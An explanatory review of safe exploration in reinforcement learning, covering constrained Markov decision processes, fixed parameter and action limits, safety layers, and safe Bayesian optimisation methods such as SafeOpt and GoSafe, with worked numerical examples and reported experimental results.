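# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: limited parameters, batch learning and fallback policies

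## What makes learning by trial and error dangerous, and what would make it safe?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to score higher over time. Because it has to try actions before it knows what they do, some trials go badly. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can learn this way without doing unacceptable damage.

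*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) repeatedly uses the example of a helicopter learning to hover, which has all the parts of the problem. The state is the helicopter's position, speed and tilt at one moment. An action is a setting of the controls. Each action leads to a new state and brings a reward, here a number that is higher the closer the helicopter stays to its hover point. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and the policy parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine this rule. A simple controller has a handful of parameters, called gains, such as how hard to push back per degree of tilt, while a neural network may have millions, called weights. Learning means changing the parameters until the expected total reward is high.

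An agent that always repeated the best action found so far would never discover a better one. It therefore has to explore by trying actions or policies whose results are uncertain and learning from them.

### The arithmetic of random exploration

In ε-greedy, a common exploration method, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the best known action. Suppose the helicopter has four possible actions at every step, one of them fatal, and the agent never picks the fatal one except at random. If ε is 10%, the chance of a fatal action is 0.1 × 1/4, or 2.5% per step. The chance of surviving 100 steps is then 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%, so the chance of a crash is about 92%. The drone policy trained in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) issues a hundred commands per second, so 100 steps would take it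 one second.

Lowering ε mostly delays the crash. To cut the risk of a crash over 100 steps to 1%, the agent could act at random only about once in 2,500 steps, which would give it very little to learn from. Over 10,000 steps, the risk would be back at 63%.

Real dangers are less evenly spread than this, since a steep dive is harmless at altitude and fatal near the ground, but the problem remains. García and Fernández warn that ε-greedy "may even result in constant helicopter crashes". A random explorer must enter a bad state to learn that it is bad, and a crashed helicopter cannot fly back to where it started. Some states are unrecoverable even before any harm occurs, such as a dive too low and too fast to pull out of.

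More purposeful exploration is not safer by itself. The algorithm R-max treats unexplored actions as promising and seeks them out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a list of research problems by Dario Amodei and colleagues, points out that an agent following one coherent exploration plan for a long time could do more harm than an agent acting at random. It adds that a little prior knowledge is often enough to avoid danger. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

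The usual way to avoid these dangers is to let the agent crash in a simulator. Mestres and colleagues trained policies for a drone and a humanoid robot this way, then ran them on the hardware without further training. But García and Fernández note that heavy optimisation tends to exploit whatever the simulator leaves out. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected training to move into the real world, where each violation matters, because people and very complex systems are hard to simulate.

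### Putting a budget on harm

The simplest way to discourage crashes is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Ray and colleagues object that no one can tell in advance which penalty matches a given safety requirement. A penalty that is too small yields an unsafe policy, and with one that is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Experiments by Mestres and colleagues partly support this. On a squatting task for the humanoid, ordinary training with a well-chosen penalty did about as well as their constrained method, but the right penalty weight depended heavily on the task. On the drone, raising the penalties made training unstable.

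The standard alternative keeps harm in a separate account. A Markov decision process is the mathematical model of states, actions and rewards described above, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a second number at each step, the cost, which records harm or the breaking of a safety rule, and a budget *d* which a person sets:

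$$\max_{\theta}\; J_r(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d$$

Here θ denotes the policy parameters, r and c are the reward and cost at step t, and the expectation averages over all the ways an episode of T + 1 steps could turn out. Many versions also discount later steps. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget. The main reference for the framework is Eitan Altman's 1999 book, which Routledge describes as a study of one controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. In 2019 Ray and colleagues proposed the framework as the common formalism for safe exploration.

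The constraint's weakness is that it limits only the expected cost. Suppose a scraped landing skid costs 1, a crash that destroys the machine costs 1,000, and the budget is 1 per flight. One policy scrapes the skid on every flight. Another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing on each flight and otherwise flies perfectly. Both have an expected cost of 1 per flight and so satisfy the constraint, although the second policy has a 63% chance of at least one crash in 1,000 flights. For this reason, *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that the formulation gives only statistical safety guarantees.

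A limit on the average cost can also limit the chance of a violation if the cost is 1 for each step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) show in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the chance of entering an unsafe state then cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.01 therefore caps the chance of a violation at 1% per flight. However, it can also rule out policies that would stay under that 1%. A policy that leaves the safe region on one flight in 200, and then stays outside it for 100 steps, has only a 0.5% chance of a violation per flight, but its expected cost is 0.5, which is far over the budget.

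Mestres and colleagues tried directly constraining the probability that a whole episode is safe, but learning tended to stall, possibly because a signal that only shows whether the whole episode was safe is so sparse. They went back to a cumulative cost for their experiments. Stricter limits also tend to reduce reward, as Wachi and colleagues observe of constraints that must hold with probability one.

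### Four claims under one word

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call the term "safe RL" heavily overloaded. Some researchers use it to mean consistent performance, an objective that matches what people really want, or a way for humans to intervene. Others mean only that the agent stays within stated limits, but even they use the term for at least four different claims. In the table, π₀ to π_K are the policies the agent tries during training, and π_K is the final one.

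| Claim | In symbols | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| The final policy obeys the limit | J_c(π_K) ≤ d | Any number of crashes on the way there |
| Training causes fewer violations | Violations with the measure < violations without it | Any number of remaining violations |
| Every policy tried obeys the limit on average | J_c(π_k) ≤ d for every k | Rare disasters, whose chances add up over episodes |
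| No violation occurs, with high probability | P(no violation in all of training) ≥ 1 − δ | A disaster with probability up to δ |

Much of the literature supports, at most, the claim that the final policy is safe. García and Fernández found that most methods that change what the agent optimises aim for a safe final policy rather than safety during learning. Wachi and colleagues list eighteen methods that learn by acting under a limit on expected cost. One has a proof of safety during training, and five more have a proof that applies only after learning has converged.

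Experiments usually measure whether an algorithm reduces violations. Ray and colleagues recommend using the cost rate, which is the total cost of a training run divided by the number of steps. On their 18 simulated navigation tasks, they compared proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores costs, with a version that automatically adjusts a penalty to meet the budget. That version's cost rate and reward were both about a quarter of standard PPO's. They concede that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

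A limit on every policy tried is much stronger, but a violation can still become likely over many flights. If each policy has a 1% chance of a violation per flight, the chance of at least one violation in 300 flights is about 95%. Researchers considering planetary rovers or medical treatment have wanted a stricter guarantee. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires the agent to meet its constraints with probability one, even during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the test suite that Ray and colleagues used, describes the same hope informally, using the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

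These claims may describe either harm reduction or a safety guarantee. Harm reduction means fewer or milder violations than without the measure, with no proven limit on how many remain. A safety guarantee is a proof that violations stay within a stated limit, with a stated probability, if listed assumptions hold. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write that such guarantees "can only be derived from the assumptions and structure" built into the problem. They also grade safety in three levels, according to whether a method only encourages constraints, satisfies them with a set probability, or always satisfies them. They put limits on expected total cost in the lowest level. That seems slightly harsh, because such limits can be proven, but it is fair from the viewpoint of someone who owns a single helicopter, since a limit on the average doesn't rule out a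 crash on any one flight.

Mestres and colleagues present both a guarantee and harm reduction in one paper. The guarantee is a proof that, if training starts from a safe policy, then with high probability every policy tried during the run satisfies its constraint to within a margin. The margin depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of trial runs behind each update. The "high probability" is the probability that the estimates are accurate enough, not that nothing crashes. The proof also requires enough trial runs per update and small enough steps. Mestres and colleagues state that their experiments do not meet these conditions and that they have no tight figures for the biases. The harm reduction appears in the experiments, where a simulated humanoid learning to walk had a lower violation rate than with ordinary PPO.

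Any such proof also covers only what the cost function measures. If nobody assigned a cost to flying over a crowd, a policy can fly over one and stay within budget. Critics of constrained learning have argued that people still face the problem of specifying what they want, only now in the cost instead of the reward. Ray and colleagues reply that an agent can learn costs from human feedback just as it can learn rewards. They also conjecture that a rule such as not striking a human carries over from one task to the next more easily than a description of the task.

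### Where the three families of measures come from

Researchers had already classified the ideas behind today's safety measures by the mid-2010s. García and Fernández divided the field into methods that change what the agent optimises, for instance by adding constraints or considering the worst case, and methods that change how it explores, mostly by using outside knowledge. A year later, Amodei and colleagues published a looser list of research directions. Both papers include fallback policies, learning from recorded data and restrictions on the policies an agent may try.

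A fallback policy is perhaps the most intuitive safeguard. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a helicopter with a hard-coded routine that takes over near the ground and spins the propellers to gain height. This works when there are few possible failures and the designers know them all, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. A more general version lets the agent do anything from which a trusted policy could still recover, so the helicopter may dive if it has time to pull out. García and Fernández's survey classes the corresponding methods as teacher advice, where a human or a simple controller supplies the action when the agent is unsure or in danger. They saw the main drawback as timing, because a method that judges risk from the current state alone may call for help too late.

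The survey describes learning from recorded data as deriving a policy from demonstrations. In the helicopter work of Pieter Abbeel and colleagues, a teacher flies the manoeuvre, the researchers fit a model of the helicopter's dynamics to the recorded flights, and the agent finds a good policy inside that model. García and Fernández call this an off-line "and, hence, safe" way to learn. The last step, however, is to fly the real helicopter with the new policy, which is again a trial with an uncertain result. García and Fernández also ask what the agent should do in a state that nobody demonstrated.

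The constrained criterion restricts which policies are allowed. García and Fernández picture the allowed policies as a small region inside the space of all policies. Policies can also be restricted more crudely. The winners of a 2009 helicopter competition started from several neural networks that copied error-free teachers and allowed only slight changes to them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests limiting how far exploration may stray from a baseline policy learned from demonstrations, or letting a quadcopter explore freely as long as it is high above the ground. García and Fernández considered the constrained approach the most natural answer to safe exploration, but they also listed its drawbacks. The right threshold is hard to choose, many of the resulting problems are computationally intractable, and a limit on long-run averages does not prevent a fatal mistake in the short term.

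## What does a fixed limit on parameters or actions prevent?

The simplest way to restrict what an agent may try is to set a limit before learning starts. This can be a limit on the policy parameters, such as a permitted range for a controller's gain, or on the actions, such as a cap on motor torque that holds whatever the parameters are. Alternatively, a designer can choose a mathematical form for the policy that keeps the system stable at every parameter value, so the agent can try any of them.

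### A safe range for one gain

Consider a balancing machine whose tilt x grows by 20% per step if nothing pushes back. The controller applies an action u in proportion to the tilt:

$$x' = 1.2x + bu,\qquad u=-kx \quad\Rightarrow\quad x'=(1.2-bk)\,x$$

Here x′ is the tilt one step later, b is how strongly the action moves the machine, and the gain k is the only policy parameter. Each step multiplies the tilt by 1.2 − bk. The machine is stable (the tilt dies away) only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so bk must lie between 0.2 and 2.2. Below that range the push is too weak, and above it the push overshoots, so the machine swings further to the other side each time.

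Suppose the designer believes that b is 1 and lets the agent try any gain from 0.3 to 2.0. The table shows what happens for other values of b.

| True b | Stable gains | Factor at k = 0.3 | Factor at k = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 4.4 | 1.05 (unstable) | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 2.2 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1.1 | 0.6 | −2.8 (unstable) |

The gain at the top of the range is unstable if b is 2, because the factor is then −2.8 and a tilt of one degree passes 60 degrees in four steps. The gain at the bottom is unstable if b is 0.5. Only gains between 0.4 and 1.1 are stable for every b from 0.5 to 2. In general, the safe range runs from 0.2 divided by the smallest possible b to 2.2 divided by the largest. If the largest is 11 or more times the smallest, no gain is safe for every possible b. How well the limit works therefore depends on how accurately the designer knows b.

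The safe range can also exclude the best policy. A gain of 1.2/b removes the whole tilt in one step. If b is 0.5, that gain is 2.4, far outside the range. The best allowed gain, 1.1, leaves 65% of the tilt after each step, so the machine needs 11 steps to remove 99% of it.

A stable machine can also violate a safety limit. If b is 0.5 and the gain k is 0.42, the factor is 0.99, so the machine is stable. But a steady wind that adds a tenth of a degree per step will eventually tilt it by 10 degrees, which would exceed a safety limit of 5 degrees.

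### Why safe parameters rarely form a box

Giving each parameter its own range amounts to drawing a box in the space of parameters. The safe set usually has some other shape, because whether one value is safe depends on the others. Take a trolley with position p and velocity v, where p′ = p + v and v′ = v + u. Its controller has two gains, one that pulls it back to the origin and one that brakes it, so u = −k₁p − k₂v. The standard stability test gives the condition

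$$0<k_1<k_2<2+\tfrac{1}{2}k_1$$

which describes a triangle. The pairs (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 2) are both stable, but any box that contains them also contains (1.5, 1), where the pull is too strong for the brake. The largest box that fits inside the triangle covers only a quarter of it.

This problem is worse in neural networks because the weights of successive layers multiply. Suppose a network has two weights in a chain, so its gain is w₁ × w₂, and the gain must lie between 0.4 and 1.1. The weights 10 and 0.08 are safe in either order, but two weights of 10 give a gain of 100. If both weights share one range, that range can be about 0.64 to 1.04. For a chain of ten weights, the shared range shrinks to about 0.913 to 1.009.

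Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *React to Surprises* that certifying the stability or safety of full-sized networks is usually difficult or impossible, especially during training. They also describe a classic control problem in which the optimal policy can lie very close to unstable ones in parameter space. There, a box of allowed parameters that kept a comfortable margin from the unstable policies would exclude the optimal one. An agent could widen a cautious box as data come in, but the method's safety would then depend on the rule for widening it.

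### Policy forms that keep the system stable

For linear systems, control theorists developed an alternative to the box in the late 1970s, called the Youla parameterisation. *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (2021) explains that it represents every stabilising controller of a given linear system through one freely chosen stable component. Unlike a box, it therefore excludes no stabilising controller.

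The method needs a base controller that already stabilises the system and a model that predicts the next measurement. At each step, the controller subtracts the prediction from the actual measurement. Barbara and colleagues call the difference a "surprise". A learned filter turns the surprises into a correction, which the controller adds to the base action. The filter must be stable, meaning that its output dies away once its input stops, but is otherwise unrestricted.

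The balancing machine shows why this works. Let b be 1, let the base gain be 1, and let w be an outside disturbance such as a gust:

$$x'=1.2x+u+w,\qquad u=-x+q\,e \quad\Rightarrow\quad x'=0.2x+q\,e+w$$

The surprise e is the part of the current tilt that the model failed to predict, which is the previous gust. The agent's actions don't affect e, so the correction cannot affect its own later values, and the machine is stable for every value of the parameter q. If the agent instead added a correction of qx, based on the tilt itself, any q above 0.8 would make the machine unstable.

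This guarantee has the same two weaknesses as the range of gains. It allows very large corrections. With a q of 1,000, the machine is stable, but a gust of a tenth of a degree causes a correction of 100 degrees. It also depends on the model. If b is really 2 but the model assumes 1, each surprise contains part of the agent's own last action, and the machine is stable only for q between about −0.09 and 0.83.

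Barbara and colleagues use as the filter a recurrent neural network that is stable for any setting of its weights, so ordinary training methods can adjust the weights without checking stability. In one simulated test, they rewarded the agent only for using little control effort. Doing nothing would have used the least effort but made the system unstable. The agent instead found a stable policy that used less effort than the base controller. In another test, they compared their policy with one whose network received raw measurements instead of surprises. The comparison policy sometimes became unstable during training, and some versions looked stable over the 100-second training runs but diverged in longer tests. The policies that reacted to surprises stayed stable and came close to the optimum.

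In the third test, the model was uncertain because the pole to be balanced could have a mass anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. To keep the system stable across that range, Barbara and colleagues had to limit how strongly the network could amplify its input. For nonlinear systems with incomplete measurements and outside disturbances, they prove only a weaker form of stability, in which the effect of unknown disturbances stays bounded.

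*Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) extends the approach to fast flight by combining a free stable component with a known stabilising controller. Many earlier methods for nonlinear systems assume a base controller that works from any starting state, but engineers usually have only one designed for small deviations from one operating point. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback plus learnable nonlinear Youla dynamics* (2026) therefore extends the approach to policies that are stable only near that point. Such a policy might keep a helicopter stable while it hovers but not while it recovers from a steep dive.

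### Capping the action

Designers can cap actions without knowing how the policy works internally. The motor cannot push harder than the cap, however bad the parameters become. But the cap limits only the force of each action, and many weak pushes in the wrong direction can still add up to a crash.

A cap can also make recovery impossible. Suppose b is 1 and the balancing machine's action cannot exceed 1 in either direction. A tilt of x grows by 0.2x per step without a push, so beyond a tilt of 5 even the strongest push cannot stop the growth. Halving the cap limits the machine to gentler pushes but lowers this threshold to 2.5.

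Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, start with a low torque cap and relax it as the robot proves safer. They assume that the worst possible damage is proportional to torque. Expected damage is then at most the cap multiplied by the unsafety rate, which is the share of time steps in which the robot breaks a safety rule. After each batch of trial runs, they set

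$$T_{\text{lim}}=\frac{D_{\text{safe}}}{p_u+\Delta p_1+\Delta p_2}$$

where D_safe is the damage they will tolerate and p_u is the unsafety rate just measured. The other two terms predict how much that rate could rise because of the new cap and the policy update. Both predictions pessimistically treat every changed action as unsafe. With D_safe at 0.5, a predicted rate of 50% gives a cap of 1 newton-metre, and a rate of 20% gives 2.5.

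Held and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation to swirl a cup without tipping it, then moved the policy to a second simulation with masses and damping 10 to 100 times lower. The torque cap started at 0.1 newton-metres and could rise to 3, by at most 5% per update, so reaching the maximum took at least 70 updates. Over five runs, the method kept expected damage below the limit, while a fixed cap of 3 led to heavy expected damage early on. When either prediction was left out, expected damage exceeded the limit. In tests with other damage limits, some trials went over the limit even with the full method, which the researchers attribute to small batches of trial runs.

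A real robot holding a cup of almonds ran the policy for about eight minutes at a time, five times with the method and five times with no torque cap. It spilled 7.8 almonds on average with the method and 18.2 without. This is good evidence that the method reduces harm, but the guarantee was weaker than in simulation. The method is meant to start with a cap below D_safe, so that even a robot that is unsafe at every step stays within the limit. Friction in the real arm forced a starting cap of 1.8, above the D_safe of 1.3, so the first batch was within the limit only if the robot was unsafe less than about 72% of the time.

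### Correcting each action

A uniform cap restricts the robot even where strong actions are harmless. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, instead correct an action only when they predict that it would break a limit. They take a measurable quantity c, such as a temperature, that must stay below a limit C. From logs of single steps, they train a small neural network g to estimate how much each part of the action a changes c:

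$$c(s')\approx c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a$$

A "safety layer" then replaces the agent's action with the nearest one whose predicted result stays within the limit. Suppose the temperature is 24 degrees, the limit is 25, and each unit of action adds 2 degrees. If the agent chooses an action of 1, the predicted temperature is 26, so the layer reduces the action to 0.5. If at most one limit restricts the action at a time, a short formula gives the replacement action without a search.

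Dalal and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each of four simulated tasks, in which a ball or spaceship had to avoid walls. With the safety layer, they counted no violations in ten runs of each task. Penalties for approaching the walls failed to prevent violations at any of the six distances the researchers tried. The layer also sped up learning, and on both spaceship tasks the agent learned to reach the target only with the layer.

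The count of zero comes from test episodes run after each training episode and excludes the random episodes that supplied the data, some of which could end at a wall. Dalal and colleagues compare those endings to a cautious fallback policy taking over an industrial system before real damage occurs. They started correcting actions before the agent reached the true boundary, to allow for momentum, and they assume that one or a few steps are enough to avoid danger. When they held one random action fixed through each data-gathering episode, the network predicted better but the safety layer worked less well.

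### Making the policy simple near danger

Guaranteeing that a policy never crosses the limit requires checking it everywhere it could do so, which is hard for a neural network. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) makes the check manageable by forcing the network to be affine in a buffer zone beside the unsafe region, meaning that its output there is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The policy can be as complicated as necessary elsewhere.

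An affine function's value at any point in a flat-sided region is a weighted average of its values at the corners. If the robot's dynamics were also affine, it would be enough to check that the policy moves the robot away from the limit at each corner. Because real dynamics are not affine, Bouvier and colleagues estimate ε, the largest error of an affine approximation in the buffer, and require the robot to retreat from the limit at a speed of at least 2ε at every corner. One ε covers the error at the corners and the other the error between them. The robot then cannot cross the buffer, provided the buffer is too wide to jump over in one time step.

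They tested the method on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to reach a target beside a forbidden region, running each trained policy for 500 episodes.

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Target reached without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Affine buffer | 100% | 93.4% |
| PPO-Barrier, which learns a safety certificate | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| CPO, which limits expected cost | 89.9% | 2.0% |
| TD3, a standard algorithm, with a penalty | 28.4% | 12.0% |

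The affine form does not make a policy safe by itself. When Bouvier and colleagues trained the same kind of policy without penalizing violations, only 41.6% of episodes had none. The form makes safety easy to check, but training still has to find a policy that passes, and they say it may not. Their guarantee therefore covers the finished policy, not the exploration that produced it. While the arm was learning, the simulator blocked any move into the forbidden region. The proof also fails if the estimate of ε is too low. The number of corners doubles with each dimension, so a box in 30 dimensions has over a billion.

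The method also requires actions that directly change the limited quantity's speed. A motor that sets a robot's velocity can stop it at a line, but one that sets only its acceleration has to start braking earlier. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems*, extend the buffer to cover speed as well as position, so the permitted speed towards the limit falls steadily to zero as the robot gets closer. They demonstrated this on a simulated pendulum and a simulated space shuttle landing. The guarantee covers only trajectories that enter the buffer below the permitted speed, because no policy can keep a robot from crossing the limit if it arrives there still moving forward.

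## Can the agent find out which parameter values are safe while it learns?

An agent could start from a few parameter values that engineers know to be safe and widen the range as it gathers trials. It then needs a rule for judging whether untried values are safe.

The best-known rules come from Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods that look for the best input to an unknown function in as few trials as possible. Here the input is a setting of the policy parameters θ, such as a controller's two gains. The function f(θ) is the score of a whole trial, such as one flight, with that setting. The agent sees this score with random noise added. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) calls such a method safe only if every setting it tries respects the limit, not just the final one.

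### How SafeOpt enlarges the safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that aims never to try a setting whose score is below a threshold h. It has to start with at least one safe setting, which may perform poorly.

After each trial, the agent fits a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model gives every setting a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ, which expresses how uncertain the prediction is. A function called the kernel determines how strongly the scores of two settings are correlated, and the correlation fades as the settings move apart. The agent then draws a band around the prediction, from a lower bound ℓ to an upper bound u:

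$$\ell(\theta)=\mu(\theta)-\beta\,\sigma(\theta),\qquad u(\theta)=\mu(\theta)+\beta\,\sigma(\theta)$$

A larger β makes the band wider and the agent more cautious. Suppose scores vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a nearly noise-free trial scores 0.8. At a setting whose correlation with the tested one is 0.99, the predicted score is 0.79 and the standard deviation is 0.14. If β is 2, the band at that setting runs from 0.51 to 1.07. At a more distant setting, with a correlation of 0.9, the band runs from −0.15 to 1.59, so the agent cannot rule out a negative score.

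SafeOpt also assumes a maximum slope L, which limits how much the score can change per unit of change in the parameters. A new setting θ′ joins the safe set if some setting θ already in the set satisfies

$$\ell(\theta)-L\,|\theta'-\theta|\;\ge\; h$$

For example, a policy might have a single gain, a safety threshold of 0 for its score and an assumed maximum slope of 2. If the lower bound on the score at a gain of 1 is 0.5, the score cannot fall below 0 within a distance of 0.5/2 = 0.25, so the agent declares all gains from 0.75 to 1.25 safe. If a trial at 1.25 then gives a lower bound of 0.4 there, the safe set grows by 0.4/2 = 0.2, to 1.45. But if the true slope reaches 4, a gain of 1.25 may score as low as 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, and the agent would find this out only by trying it. SafeOpt also keeps the highest lower bound it has computed for each setting, so the safe set never shrinks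 and a setting that enters it by mistake stays there.

The agent then chooses which safe setting to try. Some settings might be the best, because their upper bound is higher than every lower bound in the set. Others, usually near the edge, might enlarge the safe set if they score well. SafeOpt considers both groups and tries the setting with the widest band. Sui and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule that always tries the safe setting with the highest upper bound. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck, because it ignored low-scoring settings at the edge that would have enlarged the safe set to include better ones.

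Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting tried during training scores at least h, and that the agent eventually gets close to the best setting it can reach by safe steps from its starting point. The proof assumes a correct slope limit, a large enough β and a known limit on how irregular the score function is. The guarantee covers the score without noise, so a gust could still wreck a flight with a setting that counts as safe. The 2026 review defines safety more strictly, applying the safety limit to the noisy result of each trial.

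### Tests on records and on a drone

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on random functions drawn from the same Gaussian process that the algorithm assumed. They also tested it on recorded film ratings and on recordings of how the muscles of rats with spinal cord injuries responded to electrical stimulation. SafeOpt rarely made unsafe choices, while a standard Bayesian optimiser made them much more often.

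In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause were the first to use the method on a real robot. They tuned two gains that control a small drone's horizontal position. In each trial the drone had to move one metre, and they scored the following five seconds. They deliberately included some settings that would certainly cause a crash in the grid of 10,000. They set the safety threshold close to the starting controller's score because they expected an unstable controller to score much worse.

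Over 30 flights, the drone never used a setting below the threshold, and it ended with a much faster and smoother response. A standard Bayesian optimiser would have begun with the setting the model was most uncertain about, which was unstable.

The proof does not cover this experiment. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the slope limit, which they saw as one more number to tune, and declared a setting safe whenever its own lower bound was above the threshold. They also set β to 2 instead of calculating it. The only evidence of safety is therefore the 30 flights, and a method with a 5% chance of a violation per flight would complete 30 flights without one about 21% of the time.

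### Reaching safe settings on the far side of unsafe ones

SafeOpt can only find settings that are connected to its starting point by other safe settings. If gains from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 5 are safe but those in between are not, an agent that starts at 1.5 will never try 4.5, even if 4.5 is the best gain.

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, remove this restriction by watching the robot during each trial. SafeOpt treats a trial as a single event with a score at the end, whereas a person or program that monitors a robot can interrupt it before anything breaks. GoSafe therefore learns which settings are safe from which states of the robot, and uses these settings as backup controllers. It works in three stages:

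1. The agent explores from the usual starting state, as in SafeOpt.
2. It varies the starting state as well, trying only combinations that it can already show to be safe. This reveals from which states each backup controller can keep the robot safe.
3. It tries settings from anywhere in the parameter space. If the robot reaches the edge of the states from which a backup controller is known to work, that controller takes over.

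The order matters because an agent that skipped the second stage would know few recoverable states and have to interrupt many trials. Baumann and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, GoSafe finds the best safe setting overall while avoiding failures with high probability. They also ran it on a real Furuta pendulum, a pendulum on a motorised rotating arm. However, the agent uses the same kind of confidence band to decide which backup controllers are safe and when to switch to them. If the band is wrong, the backup may start too late or fail to recover the robot.

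### What happens when β is a guess

The guarantee depends on a large enough β. In the notation used here, the formula that Sui and colleagues give is

$$\beta_t=\sqrt{2B^2+300\,\gamma_t\,\ln^3(t/\delta)}$$

where B is the limit on the function's irregularity, t is the number of the trial, and γ measures how much t trials can reveal about the function. With γ at 1 and δ at 1%, β is at least 171 on the first trial. A band that extends 171 standard deviations to each side would almost never allow the agent to declare a new setting safe.

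In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation they know of replaced such formulas with a rule of thumb, which does not keep the guarantee. The drone experiment used a β of 2, GoSafe used 3, and another project used 4.

To test whether this matters in practice, they generated 100 random functions that satisfied SafeOpt's assumptions. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, all from one quarter of the interval on which the function was defined. They then checked whether a band with β = 2 contained the function over the whole interval. The band failed for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. This is close to the largest standard deviation possible with that average, which is about 4,450 and would occur if the band failed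 on every data set for some functions and on none for the rest. The failures were therefore concentrated in some functions, and someone tuning a single machine cannot tell in advance whether its score function is one of them.

A faulty band does not always cause a violation, because the agent may never try the settings where the band is wrong. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt itself, with the correct kernel and a correct slope limit. On the worst of the 100 functions, 2,862 of 10,000 runs broke the safety limit, and the average across all functions was 3.95%. They compared these results with those from a version of SafeOpt that calculates β from a newer and much tighter formula, with δ set to 1%. This formula also needs a limit B on the function's irregularity. The true irregularity was 10 for every function.

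| How SafeOpt set β | Runs that could not start exploring | Runs with a violation (average) | Runs with a violation (worst function) | Final score (share of the best possible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess of 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.8% |
| Formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.8% |
| Formula, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Formula, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

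The scores in the last column count from the safety threshold, so a setting exactly at the threshold scores 0%.

With the correct B, the formula prevented every violation but left almost a third of runs unable to start, which helps explain why practitioners prefer to guess β. In the newer formula, β equals B plus a term for the noise, so in these runs it was always above 10, more than five times the usual guess of 2. In the earlier example with a score of 0.8, raising β from 2 to 10 reduces the lower bound at the closer setting from 0.51 to −0.62, so that setting no longer counts as safe.

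A guess may still work well on a particular robot, and Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that SafeOpt has succeeded in several applications. They conclude that SafeOpt makes exploration cautious but does not ensure that hard safety limits are met in practice. Someone could find a good β by trial and error, but those trials could break the limit.

### Why users cannot know the smoothness bound

The limit B applies to a quantity called the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm, or RKHS norm, of the score function. The functions that the model allows are sums of bumps with the shape of the kernel, or limits of such sums. If the bumps have centres θᵢ and weights αᵢ, the function and its norm are

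$$f(\theta)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(\theta,\theta_i),\qquad \|f\|_k=\sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j \alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(\theta_i,\theta_j)}$$

If the kernel equals 1 at its centre, a single bump of height 1 has a norm of 1. A function with 100 such bumps, spaced far apart, has the same highest value and steepest slope but a norm of 10. So an engineer can know how high the score can go and how fast it can change without knowing the norm.

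Measurements can't provide an upper limit on the norm either, since the function may have more bumps where nobody has measured. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm and found none that turns realistic knowledge about a machine into such a limit. Several can estimate the norm from exact function values, but in general the estimates are too low, and underestimating the norm is the dangerous kind of error. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a later summary for control engineers, that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on such a limit.

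Choosing a very high B for safety doesn't solve the problem, because the agent may then be unable to explore. It is also hard to say what counts as very high when nobody can relate B to the machine.

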